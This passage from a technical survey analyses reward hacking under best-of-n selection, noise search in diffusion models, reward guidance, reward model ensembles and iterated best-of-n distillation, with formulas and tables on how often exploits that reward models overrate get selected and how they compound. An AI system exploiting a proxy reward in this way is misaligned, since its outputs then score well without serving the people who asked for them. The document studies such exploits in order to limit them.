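Ma and colleagues expect local search to limit verifier hacking because it changes a candidate only slightly each time, whereas random search covers the whole space of seeds and quickly finds those the reward model overrates. On ImageNet, zero-order search and search over paths preserved more variety than random search. But when the steps of zero-order search were too large, FID began to worsen after about 1,000 network evaluations.

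The extra variety arises because each picture's search starts from its own random seed and stays nearby, so the final seeds remain spread out. This doesn't mean that each picture is less likely to be an exploit. On DrawBench, zero-order search with the Aesthetic predictor reached an Aesthetic score of 6.33 and a CLIPScore of 0.69, almost the same as random search with an equal budget. Gemini also scored both local searches lower than random search, whichever reward model they used.

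Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIRA* that limiting changes to the noise is the wrong safeguard, because nearby seeds can produce very different pictures. They compare their method with Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), a gradient search that penalises improbable noise. In one example, they used DNO to maximise the Aesthetic score for a picture of a fly, and it produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it.

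Their proposition states that closeness between seeds does not imply closeness between the resulting distributions of images. They prove it for a simple process with T steps, $x_{t-1}=\theta x_t+\epsilon_t$, which starts from the seed $z$ and adds independent normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$ at each step. The final value is normally distributed with mean $\theta^T z$. For two seeds and $|\theta|>1$, the divergence is

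$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,\|z_1-z_2\|^2.$$

With many steps and $\sigma=1$, the factor in front of the squared distance is about $(\theta^2-1)/2$. Two seeds that are 0.1 apart then have a divergence of 0.015 nats if $\theta=2$ and 2 nats if $\theta=20$. The proof shows only that no single step size is safe for every generator. For any fixed $\theta$, the divergence shrinks to zero as the seeds move together, so small enough steps would work in this example. As evidence that the problem arises in practice, Zhai and colleagues show example pictures that change markedly after tiny changes to the noise.

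Their own method, MIRA, penalises changes to the images. If $z_0$ is the original seed, the aim is to minimise

$$-\hat r(x_0)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_0\mid z)\,\|\,p(x_0\mid z_0)\big),$$

where $x_0$ is the finished picture and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This divergence is too hard to compute for images, so MIRA replaces it with

$$\sum_t\sigma_t^2\Big(\|s(x_t\mid z_0)\|^2-\|s(x_t\mid z)\|^2\Big),$$

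averaged over runs. Here $s$ is the direction that the generator estimates at each step and $\sigma_t^2$ is the noise variance. The generator computes these directions anyway, so the penalty is cheap to obtain.

The replacement is a loose approximation. It compares two totals, so very different pictures with equal totals incur no penalty. Unlike a KL divergence, it can also be negative. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values in their measurements to sampling error and leave analysis of the approximation's accuracy to future work.

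The researchers tested MIRA with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts for 45 animals, using the Aesthetic score as the reward. GPT-4o compared each method's pictures with ordinary ones from the same generator.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Minutes per picture | Preferred to ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.37 | 0.04 | – |
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 1.64 | 55.6% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 5 | 42.2% |
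| MIRA | 5.65 | 5 | 60.0% |

DNO is a clear case of reward hacking. It got by far the highest score, but GPT-4o judged its pictures worse than ordinary ones. MIRA avoided this, but it raised the score by only 0.28, compared with 0.74 for best-of-50, and took three times as long. Part of its advantage over DNO may come from optimising less.

With equal computing time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA to best-of-50 on 24 of 45 prompts (53%), which is too close to show which method is better. In a separate comparison over five random seeds, the figure was 62%. It was much higher, about 80%, when the reward was just the brightness or darkness of the picture.

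GPT-4o was not a neutral judge, because its instructions named the reward and asked for soft light and natural colours without excessive sharpening, qualities that DNO's pictures often lack. Better evidence comes from 100 volunteers, who chose MIRA over DNO in 80% of comparisons when both methods used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in 56% when both used the larger Stable Diffusion XL. The volunteers compared MIRA only with other gradient searches, so their choices don't show whether it is better than best-of-n.

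### Searching at every denoising step

When a sampler adds fresh noise at each step, a program can search over that noise as well as the starting seed. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) treats each step as a separate contextual bandit problem. The context is the prompt and the unfinished image, and each possible noise array is an arm. An arm's reward is the score of the generator's current guess at the finished image.

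At each step, the *epsilon-greedy* search starts from a random noise array and runs 20 rounds with four candidates each. Each candidate has a 0.4 probability of being a new random array, which lets the search leave a poor region. Otherwise, it is a small change to the current array, which lets the search improve within a good region. After each round, the search moves to the candidate with the highest score.

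Ramesh and Mardani's search needs 80 times as many network evaluations as making one picture, but they compare it with best-of-4, which needs only four times as many. Best-of-80 would need as many evaluations as the search. If scores vary roughly normally across seeds, we can use the gain from best-of-4 to roughly estimate the gain from best-of-80. The table gives this estimate for their Stable Diffusion 1.5 results.

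| Reward | No search | Best-of-4 | Best-of-80 (estimate) | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.565 | 0.711 |
| CLIP similarity to the prompt | 0.246 | 0.267 | 0.297 | 0.297 |

The search goes far beyond what best-of-80 would likely find when the target is brightness, but it seems to have no advantage at equal compute when the target is similarity to the prompt, which is closer to what a user wants.

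Every score Ramesh and Mardani report is for the reward that the search was maximising, so readers cannot detect hacking from the scores, but the descriptions of the pictures suggest it. To make pictures easier to compress, the search often blurred them, shrank the subject or produced a cartoon. With larger changes to the noise, it sometimes returned an all-white or single-colour image. Ramesh and Mardani also claim that searching only at generation time avoids a loss of variety, but they did not measure variety, and the fall in recall on ImageNet is evidence against the claim.

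### Guidance compared with best-of-n

*Reward guidance* uses the gradient of the reward to push the unfinished picture towards a higher score at every denoising step. Like training with a KL penalty, it usually aims to reweight the generator's pictures in proportion to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The correct push depends on an average over all the pictures that the unfinished one could become. That average would take too long to compute, so most programs estimate it from one or a few possible finished pictures.

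Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, show that this shortcut causes overshooting even when the reward is exactly right. Suppose ordinary outputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward is $-(x-3)^2$ and $\lambda=1$. The intended distribution has mean 2 and variance 0.33. Guidance with one possible ending gives a variance of 0.14 and a mean of about 3.2, which is past the highest reward at $x=3$. More endings help only slowly, because using $k$ of them moves the result by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log k}$.

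They call this overshooting reward hacking, a broader use of the term, since nothing in the example depends on a reward model's mistakes. Their remedy is to *damp* the guidance, or weaken it early on, when the final picture is still uncertain. In one test with FLUX, the reward measured how blue the picture was. Ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damped guidance kept the fox orange and turned its sweater and the background blue.

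Guidance can also fail to steer outputs toward the better of two very different kinds of picture. Suppose half of all ordinary outputs belong to a good group and half to a bad one, and the reward is constant within each group. The reward's gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so guidance gives a good output only half the time. Best-of-n fails only if every draw is bad, so it succeeds with probability $1-2^{-n}$, or 94% for four draws.

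Something similar seems to happen with real pictures. Dandapanthula and Boffi asked FLUX for a diner with a neon sign that includes the word "ECLIPSE". The reward was how strongly a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the word was clearly readable. Guidance led to reward hacking, damping helped slightly, and best-of-n improved the result substantially. This is probably because the seed largely determines whether the letters come out right, while small pixel changes can raise the score without correcting them. The evidence for the best-of-n improvement is the Qwen score itself and some example pictures, which is weaker than a separate judge's rating would be.

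### Learned shortcuts

Predicting scores in advance could avoid the need to generate a picture from every seed. Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, train a small network to predict a picture's score from only the prompt and the seed. They rank many seeds by predicted score and generate a picture from the best one. This could work because some seeds suit a prompt better than others, and the prompt and the noise begin to interact at the first denoising steps.

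Predictors that never run the generator are simpler than those that use its early computations, and they gave larger average gains with much less compute. The results also depended on which preference score the predictors were trained on.

Even a weak predictor can be useful when checking a seed takes almost no compute. If predicted and actual scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, choosing the best of 1,000 seeds by prediction raises the actual score by 0.97 standard deviations on average, almost as much as generating four full pictures and keeping the best. The predictor's random mistakes do little harm, because a seed it overrates by chance usually gives an ordinary picture. But the predictor learns from the reward model's scores, so it can also learn to favour seeds whose pictures exploit the reward model. Kim and Mills evaluate the pictures with several learned preference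 scores and examine where the scores disagree. This can expose a bias in one score but not a bias they all share.

A network can also learn to *change* the noise. Kim and Mills note that some earlier methods adjust the seed to the prompt before generation. If engineers train such a network to raise a reward model's score, the optimisation happens once, during training, and then affects every picture. The generator's weights stay the same, but the distribution of its pictures changes, much as it would if the engineers had trained the generator itself.

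For this kind of network, a penalty on the noise is more useful than MIRA's argument suggests. If the distribution of the noise moves by $d$ nats, the distribution of pictures can move by at most $d$ nats, because a fixed sampler maps noise to pictures and cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The proposition by Zhai and colleagues is about the distance between two individual seeds, so it doesn't conflict with this limit. As with a trained generator, a rare exploit can still become much more common even when the divergence is small.

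## Three kinds of independence, and which results need them

The results so far rest on three different assumptions of independence, and a result may need one of them without needing the others.

- *The candidates are independent of one another.* Seeing one candidate doesn't help anyone guess the next.
- *The error is independent of quality.* Among the base policy's outputs, the reward model overrates good and bad ones equally often and by the same amounts.
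- *The error is independent of the source.* Whatever generator or search produced the candidates, the reward model is no more likely to overrate them than the outputs on which engineers tested it.

In the Australian example, only the assumption about candidates clearly holds, because the program draws the four answers separately. The reward model badly overrates only a wrong answer, so its error depends on quality. The generator and the reward model may also have learned from the same web pages that call Sydney the capital, in which case the generator will often produce the answer that the reward model overrates.

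### Candidates that resemble one another

Candidates are not independent when they share some of their randomness. For example, a program might write one opening sentence and continue it in 100 ways, or make 100 small variations on one noise seed. The amplification factor is still at most n, and the winner's average error is still at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, provided that each candidate, taken alone, follows the base policy.

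If an exploit has a base probability of 0.001, the chance that at least one of 100 candidates is an exploit is at most 10%. With independent draws, it is 9.5%. It would be exactly 10% if the program spread its candidates out so that no two could be exploits at once, and 0.1% if all 100 were copies of a single draw. Compared with independent draws, dependence can therefore reduce the risk a great deal but can hardly increase it.

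Similar candidates also make the search less useful. Suppose the scores are standard normal and every pair has correlation $\rho$. We can then write each score as $\sqrt{\rho}\,Z+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,W_i$, where $Z$ is common to all the candidates and the $W_i$ are independent. $Z$ moves every score equally, so the winner's average score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i U_i\big]=m_n\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $m_n$ is again the mean of the largest of n independent standard normal numbers. With $\rho=0.5$, the best of 100 candidates averages 1.77 instead of 2.51, about the same as the best of 16 independent ones.

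The effect on true reward depends on whether the candidates share error or quality. Suppose quality and error each have standard deviation 1, and the candidates share half the variance of either quality or error. In both cases, their scores have a correlation of 0.25, and the best of 100 has an average score of 3.07. If the candidates share part of their error, the winner's average quality is 2.05, higher than the 1.77 for independent candidates, because an error common to all of them cannot change which one is chosen. If they share part of their quality, the winner's average quality is 1.02, because the candidates differ less in quality but just as much in error.

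### Exploits concentrated on a few prompts

Even when a program draws independently for every prompt, an exploit's average probability over prompts can be misleading. Suppose an exploit has a base probability of 0.1 on 1% of prompts and never occurs on the rest. Its average is 0.001, the same as for an exploit with a probability of 0.001 on every prompt. The table gives the probability that best-of-n returns each exploit, assuming it outscores everything else.

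| n | Same rate on every prompt | Concentrated, average over prompts | Concentrated, on the affected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 99.997% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | practically 100% |

Concentration always lowers the average exploit rate, because $1-(1-p)^n$ flattens out as $p$ grows, but it is much worse for the people affected. If the rate is uniform, someone who receives an exploit from best-of-100 has a 90% chance of avoiding one by asking again, whereas asking again almost never helps if the rate is concentrated.

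An engineer who draws one output for each of 10,000 prompts should expect about ten exploits in either case and cannot tell the cases apart. Drawing several outputs per prompt reveals the difference, because concentrated exploits then appear repeatedly for the same prompts.

An engineer who applies the turning-point analysis by Khalaf and colleagues to many prompts should likewise compute percentiles within each prompt. Each answer competes only with other answers to the same prompt, and some prompts produce high scores whatever the answer. Pooling all the scores would put mediocre answers to those prompts in the top percentiles.

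### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues' theorems about very high-scoring outputs require the error to be independent of quality, and they acknowledge that this assumption seems to be false in practice. Engineers can check the assumption on tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. If it holds, the scores of right and wrong answers have the same distribution apart from a constant shift. An exploit that consists only of wrong answers breaks this pattern.

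A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that light-tailed error averaging zero at every level of quality is not enough to prevent reward hacking. In their example, quality is standard normal. Outputs with a quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the reward model scores all other outputs perfectly. Most of the highest scores belong to mediocre outputs, because only those can be overrated. By a rough numerical calculation, the highest-scoring of n outputs has an average quality of about 0.6 at n = 5 but about 0.34 at n = 100.

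Kwa and colleagues state that average quality tends to 0 in this example as the score threshold rises. The limit is 1, because extremely high scores come mostly from the upper end of the mediocre band. Quality approaches that limit slowly, and best-of-1,000 sampling still averages only about 0.4. Their conclusion still holds, because quality would grow without limit if the error were independent. The example also shows that light-tailed errors can produce a rise and fall like the one Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, which supports the view that dependence explains their result.

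#### Goodhart's law without independence

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimising the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the independence assumption made both in that paper and by Kwa and colleagues, and work out two cases.

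In one case, quality $V$ and error $X$ are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. If $a>b$, the average quality of outputs with a score $U=V+X$ above a high threshold $t$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U>t]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,t.$$

Quality therefore grows without limit, as it does with independent normal errors. The correlation between score and quality among the outputs above the threshold still falls towards zero, which is why Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" form of Goodhart's law. For example, if quality and error are independent and standard normal, the correlation is 0.71 among all outputs and 0.30 among the top-scoring 1%. A weak correlation among the highest-scoring outputs therefore does not prove reward hacking.

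The result needs $a+c$ to be positive, and the condition $a>b$ ensures this. When $a+c$ is negative, as with $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, quality falls from the second draw onwards. But score and quality are then negatively correlated among ordinary outputs too, so a simple test would show that the reward model is faulty. Jointly normal errors also can't explain a peak, because they make expected quality a linear function of the score, which can only rise throughout or fall throughout. A rise followed by a fall requires a different form of dependence, as in the counterexample with the mediocre band.

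Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that negative covariance between quality and error helps the goal and positive covariance harms it. This is true at a fixed score threshold, but best-of-n fixes the number of draws instead. The winner's average quality is $m_n(a+c)/\sqrt{a+b+2c}$, which increases with $c$ when $c>-b$. The table uses $a=1$ and $b=0.5$.

| Covariance | Average quality above a high threshold, as a multiple of it | Average quality from best-of-100 |
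|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.78 | 1.85 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 2.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 2.25 |

The two columns run in opposite directions because negative covariance narrows the spread of the scores. About one output in 1,300 scores above 3 when the covariance is −0.3, compared with one in 50 when it is 0.3.

In the other case, errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger for worse outputs. Quality follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. For an output of quality $v$, the error exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-v(x^k-1)}$ for any $x\ge1$, where $k>1$ sets the weight of the tail. Averaged over all outputs, this probability is $x^{-k}$. Above a high threshold $t$, average quality is about $t^{-k}$, which falls towards zero, the lowest possible quality, as $t$ grows. If the errors had the same tail but were independent of quality, average quality would instead return to the base policy's average of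 1, and selection would be useless rather than harmful.

The weight of the error's tail makes no difference to average quality when selection is equally strong. The top millionth of outputs has an average quality of about one millionth for both $k=2$ and $k=3$. Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise that quality falls faster when the tail is lighter, but this comparison holds the score fixed instead. Among outputs that score above 100, average quality is about one ten-thousandth for $k=2$ and one millionth for $k=3$, but such scores are also about 100 times rarer for $k=3$.

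### Mistakes that the generator and the reward model share

Suppose an engineer tests a reward model on answers from many generators, and 1% of them are courteous answers naming Sydney. If the generator in use had the same rate, best-of-10 would return such an answer 9.6% of the time. If the generator learned the same misconception as the reward model and names Sydney in 10% of its answers, best-of-10 would return one 65% of the time. The formulas still hold, but the engineer's base probability is wrong. Huang and colleagues and Sriraman and Block avoid this problem in their guarantees by measuring the error on the base policy's own answers.

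Recent evidence suggests that shared mistakes are common, although it comes from comparing language models that judge text, not a generator with its reward model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with specialised decision models that apply a marking scheme. The two kinds of judge tended to be wrong on the same cases, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Shared training could explain this, but so could overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters, and the data cannot separate these causes. When the human label is doubtful, two judges marked wrong for giving the same answer may both be right.

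Choosing a model from another developer may not make errors more independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family and the larger Qwen judge had more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. Combining a judge with the conclusions of other models helped most where their errors were least alike, with a gain of 10.0 percentage points. The gain was only 3.0 points where their errors were most alike. Engineers can measure this similarity on labelled examples, which is safer than inferring it from the models' names.

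### Ensembles of reward models

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies to make the result more robust. How much this helps depends on how far the reward models' errors are independent of one another. If $m$ reward models have errors with the same variance $s^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average score has an error variance of

$$s^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big).$$

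Averaging more reward models reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. If the errors of $m$ models have equal variance and pairwise correlation $\rho$, averaging them reduces variance as much as averaging $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent models. For positive $\rho$, this number never exceeds $1/\rho$.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. By the formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives that accuracy levels off in the same way. Under its model, if one judge is right 84% of the time, ten independent judges would be right 99.9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.21, ten would be right about 97% of the time, and no number of them could exceed 98.5%.

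Best-of-n still benefits considerably. With standard normal quality and error, the sample chosen from 100 has an average quality of 1.77 using one reward model, 2.21 using the mean score of ten with that correlation, and 2.28 using the mean score of an unlimited number.

#### Experiments with different random seeds

The easiest way to build an ensemble is to train the same network several times with different random seeds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models this way and used a larger one as the true reward. The five started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training data, differing only in the order of the data and the starting values of the output layer. In some runs, they made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement among annotators.

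They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With the minimum or the penalty, true reward never declined, even at n = 12,500. The average did as well with clean labels but led to a decline with noisy ones, perhaps because all five reward models had learned from the same wrong labels. Compared with an average single reward model, the ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

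Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether shared pretraining matters. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models at the largest size had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries (mean 71.4%, standard deviation 0.8). But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 candidates, they gave their highest scores to different candidates more than half the time.

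Reward models built on the same pretrained network shared errors. When one chose the best of n samples, others built on the same network rated its choice higher than models built on different networks did. Ensembles that combined different pretraining runs therefore did better. With the largest reward models, the summaries these ensembles selected beat ordinary ones 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have some of the same biases. A second judge without that training also favoured ensembles with varied pretraining for summaries, but found no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for dialogue.

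Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a given prompt doesn't change its Bradley–Terry loss, so each model's scores can be offset by a different amount. When the models' scores are combined, these offsets don't affect which candidate has the highest average, but they can change which has the highest minimum or median. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training objective that keeps each pair's scores centred near zero.

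The two studies disagree less about best-of-n than their conclusions suggest. Eisenstein and colleagues report more failures than Coste and colleagues, but the clearest failures occurred when they trained the generator against the ensemble. Lists appeared in about half the answers to users, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble rewarded both changes, so taking the average or minimum of the members' scores could not prevent them. Their best-of-n tests went only up to n = 64, which is too few samples to learn much about rare exploits.

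#### When agreement makes an exploit more likely

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) attributes the remaining gap between proxy and true reward to the error that all ensemble members share. For a rare exploit, an ensemble can be worse than a single reward model. Suppose ordinary outputs have standard normal quality and error, with the errors independent across reward models, and an exploit with a base probability of 0.001 gets a score of 4 from every model. Under a single reward model, about 0.23% of ordinary outputs score higher than the exploit, and best-of-500 returns the exploit 12% of the time. Averaging five reward models reduces the error on ordinary outputs, so only about 0.013% of them score higher than the exploit, and best-of-500 returns it 37% of the time.

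Such an exploit barely changes the average correlation, because it affects so few outputs. Disagreement among the ensemble members does not reveal it either. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Yu and colleagues propose a penalty on unfamiliar answers that does not depend on disagreement, so it could catch an exploit that every reward model overrates, if the exploit looks unusual.

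Groups of similar judges can also outvote the rest. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the majority was wrong on 319 items of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. For 150 of them, removing one group of judges with similar errors made the majority right. Choosing which group to remove requires knowing the right answer, so this works only as a diagnosis. Here too, changing only the training seed added little variety. Two judges that differed this way had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second was worth only 0.11 of an independent judge.

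### Searches that use the scores

Searches such as zero-order search over noise seeds break the ceiling of n, but not because their candidates resemble one another. Suppose a program makes variants of a random seed $z$ by the rule

$$z'=\sqrt{1-s^2}\,z+s\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh standard normal noise and $s$ sets the size of the change. Each variant, taken alone, is again a standard normal array. A program that makes 100 variants of one random seed and then keeps the best therefore still obeys the ceiling. It stops applying when the program uses scores to decide which seed to vary, because the later candidates then no longer follow the base distribution.

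For example, suppose the exploit fills 0.1% of the space of seeds and outscores everything else. A region around it fills 5% of the space and outscores everything but the exploit. A variant of a seed in that region has a 5% chance of being the exploit. Random search with 100 seeds returns the exploit 9.5% of the time. If the program instead tries 20 random seeds and then 80 variants of the best one, it has about a 65% chance of finding the region or the exploit with the first 20. If it finds only the region, the 80 variants almost always include the exploit. The total probability of finding the exploit is about 64%, so the amplification factor is about 640 with only 100 candidates.

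A weaker ceiling still holds if the search makes its variants by the rule above. Suppose it starts from a random seed, makes $k$ variants in each round and moves to the best one. After one round, no region of seeds is more than $k$ times as likely as under the base distribution. In each later round, making variants cannot increase that factor, but choosing the best one can multiply it by up to $k$. The ceiling after $R$ rounds is therefore $k^R$, whereas best-of-n with the same number of candidates has a ceiling of $kR$. With 20 rounds of four variants, the ceiling is about a trillion for the search and 80 for best-of-n.

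The actual amplification may be far smaller, and if high scores lead the search towards good pictures, it can find better ones than random search would. But the number of candidates no longer limits how often the search returns an exploit. The KL divergence formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$ fails for the same reason. The limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ fails too, because the search can raise the average error on its candidates above anything the engineer measured on random seeds.

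### What each result needs

In the table, "base policy" means that each candidate, taken alone, follows the base policy.

| Result | Independent candidates | Error independent of quality | Source of the candidates | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n makes an exploit at most n times as likely | Not needed | Not needed | Base policy | None |
| The winner's average error is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ | Not needed | Not needed | Base policy | Sub-Gaussian errors with mean zero |
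| Best-of-n returns an exploit with probability $1-(1-p)^n$ | Needed | Not needed | Base policy | Fixed scores; the exploit outscores everything else; $p$ is the rate for the prompt in question |
| True reward has at most one turning point as n grows (Khalaf and colleagues, corrected) | Needed | Not needed | Base policy | True reward has at most one turning point as a function of the proxy percentile |
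| Tuned best-of-n has a near-optimal win rate (Sriraman and Block) | Needed | Not needed | Base policy, on whose answers the pairwise error is small | n suits the error and the coverage |
| Quality returns to average or grows without limit at high scores (Kwa and colleagues) | Not needed for a score threshold | Needed | Base policy | Conditions on the tails |
| Quality grows without limit despite dependence (Majka and El-Mhamdi) | Not needed for a score threshold | Not needed | Base policy | Joint normality; quality varies more than error |
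| Averaging m reward models divides the error variance by m | Not needed | Not needed | The outputs on which engineers measured the errors | Equal variances; errors uncorrelated across reward models |
| Pessimism loses at most twice the best candidate's margin | Not needed | Not needed | Any, including a search that uses scores | Every margin is at least as large as the error |

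## Training the generator against the reward model that selects

Most of the results so far require candidates drawn from the base policy. Engineers break this condition when they train the generator on the outputs that best-of-n selects. This method, called *best-of-n distillation*, keeps the reward model fixed and saves computation, because a single draw from the trained generator has the quality of best-of-n.

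### How rounds of selection compound

Suppose the generator learns the output distribution of best-of-n perfectly, and let $u$ again be a percentile under the base policy. A single draw from the trained generator lies below $u$ with probability $u^n$. If the program now runs best-of-n on the trained generator, all n draws lie below $u$ with probability $(u^n)^n=u^{n^2}$, which is the formula for best-of-$n^2$ on the base policy. After k rounds,

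$$\Pr(\text{percentile}\le u)=u^{n^k},$$

so k rounds of best-of-n equal one best-of-$n^k$. Group stages in sport work the same way: the best of four group winners, each from a group of four, is the best of 16 players. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, use this fact to imitate a large n while comparing only a few outputs at a time.

The table shows five rounds of best-of-4. A sample's true reward equals its score percentile, except in the top 0.1% of scores, where every sample is an exploit with a true reward of 0.

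| Rounds | Equivalent n | Probability of the exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 64 | 6.2% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 256 | 23% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 64% | 0.36 |

A single best-of-20 selection would return the exploit only 2% of the time, even though it uses the same number of outputs as five groups of four. The trained generator produces the exploit more often because the last four candidates come from a generator that has already been trained on four rounds of selection.

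The first two rounds clearly succeed and the third looks harmless, so an engineer has little warning before the fourth. If the hacking threshold for a single best-of-n is $n^*$, training reaches it after $\log n^*/\log n$ rounds. Here $n^*$ is 31, which gives about 2.5 rounds. Selection after training also counts toward the threshold, so applying best-of-16 to the generator from the fifth round is equivalent to best-of-16,384 on the base policy.

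Exploits can also spread and then disappear during training. The exploit in percentiles 98 to 99 from the earlier example would peak at 25% in the third round and almost vanish by the fifth, while an exploit at the very top would still be spreading.

In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove that if the rounds never stop, the generator settles on a final distribution, which is an equilibrium of a game in which two generators each try to outscore the other. With a fixed reward model, this distribution contains only the highest-scoring outputs. An exploit that outscores everything else therefore ends up with a probability of 1, however rare it was in the base policy. Their faster algorithm, WIND, approaches nearly the same distribution with less computation, so the probability of such an exploit rises sooner.

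### When the generator learns imperfectly

Real training only approximates best-of-n. Suppose that after each round, half the generator's outputs follow the best-of-4 distribution and half still follow the previous one. The exploit then appears in about 9% of outputs after five rounds, instead of 64%.

Whether the generator learns the exploit also depends on the number of training examples. If an engineer runs the first round on only 100 prompts, there is a 67% chance that none of the selected outputs contains the exploit, in which case the generator isn't trained on it. With 10,000 prompts, about 40 selected outputs would contain it. Generalisation can also spread the exploit to other questions. A generator trained on courteous wrong answers about capitals may start giving courteous wrong answers to questions it rarely got wrong before.

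J-BOND, the practical algorithm by Sessa and colleagues, uses very few samples. For each prompt, the program draws one answer from the generator and two from the *anchor*, a copy whose weights are a moving average of the generator's past weights. Each training step then has three parts:

1. The generator learns to imitate whichever anchor answer scores higher.
2. The generator's own answer gets a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise.
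3. The anchor's weights move slightly towards the generator's.

The second part closely matches best-of-2 at the top of the ranking, though it seems crude. An answer at the anchor's percentile $u$ scores below both anchor answers with probability $(1-u)^2$, so its average reward is $-(1-u)^2\log 16$. Ideal training on this reward, with the algorithm's penalty for leaving the anchor, makes the top outputs 1.91 times as likely as they are under the anchor. Exact best-of-2 would make them twice as likely, so this approximation hardly protects against an exploit with the highest score.

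Sessa and colleagues tested the compounding on a summarisation task. Generators trained to copy a single round of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 stopped gaining score, and those with a smaller n stopped sooner. Repeated rounds with n equal to 2 or 4 kept raising the score, with about the same score at a given KL divergence. This fits the formula, but the score was the training reward, so the curves don't show whether the summaries improved.

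Google DeepMind also used J-BOND to train its Gemma 1.1 language models. Sessa and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 on safety and instruction following. This is better evidence of real quality, although it doesn't isolate the effect of stronger selection.

Training on ranks instead of raw scores has been conjectured to resist reward hacking better than ordinary reinforcement learning. But an exploit that ranks first spreads at the same rate whatever its score, and the effect of that rate grows over repeated rounds.

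### Why most KL penalties only delay the problem

A KL penalty slows the compounding, but whether it ever stops it depends on which distribution the penalty favours. Suppose each round gives best-of-n a weight of $w$ and some other distribution $q$ a weight of $1-w$:

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\big(\pi_t^{(n)}\big)^{w}\,q^{\,1-w}.$$

This is the generator that minimises $w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_t^{(n)})+(1-w)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|q)$. It is a special case of a rule that Yang and colleagues analyse.

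If the current generator is equivalent to best-of-N on the base policy, its density is proportional to $u^{N-1}$, and best-of-n on that generator has a density proportional to $u^{nN-1}$. Multiplying the powers gives the equivalent N after the next round:

- $N\,(1+w(n-1))$ if $q$ is the previous generator
- $1+w(nN-1)$ if $q$ is the base policy.

The table applies these formulas to best-of-4 and the exploit with a base probability of 0.001.

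| Penalty in each round | Equivalent n after 5 rounds | Exploit after 5 rounds | Exploit after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 64% | practically 100% |
| Half the weight on the previous generator | 98 | 9.3% | over 99.9% |
| Half the weight on the base policy | 48 | 4.6% | 78% |
| 80% of the weight on the base policy | 3.0 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

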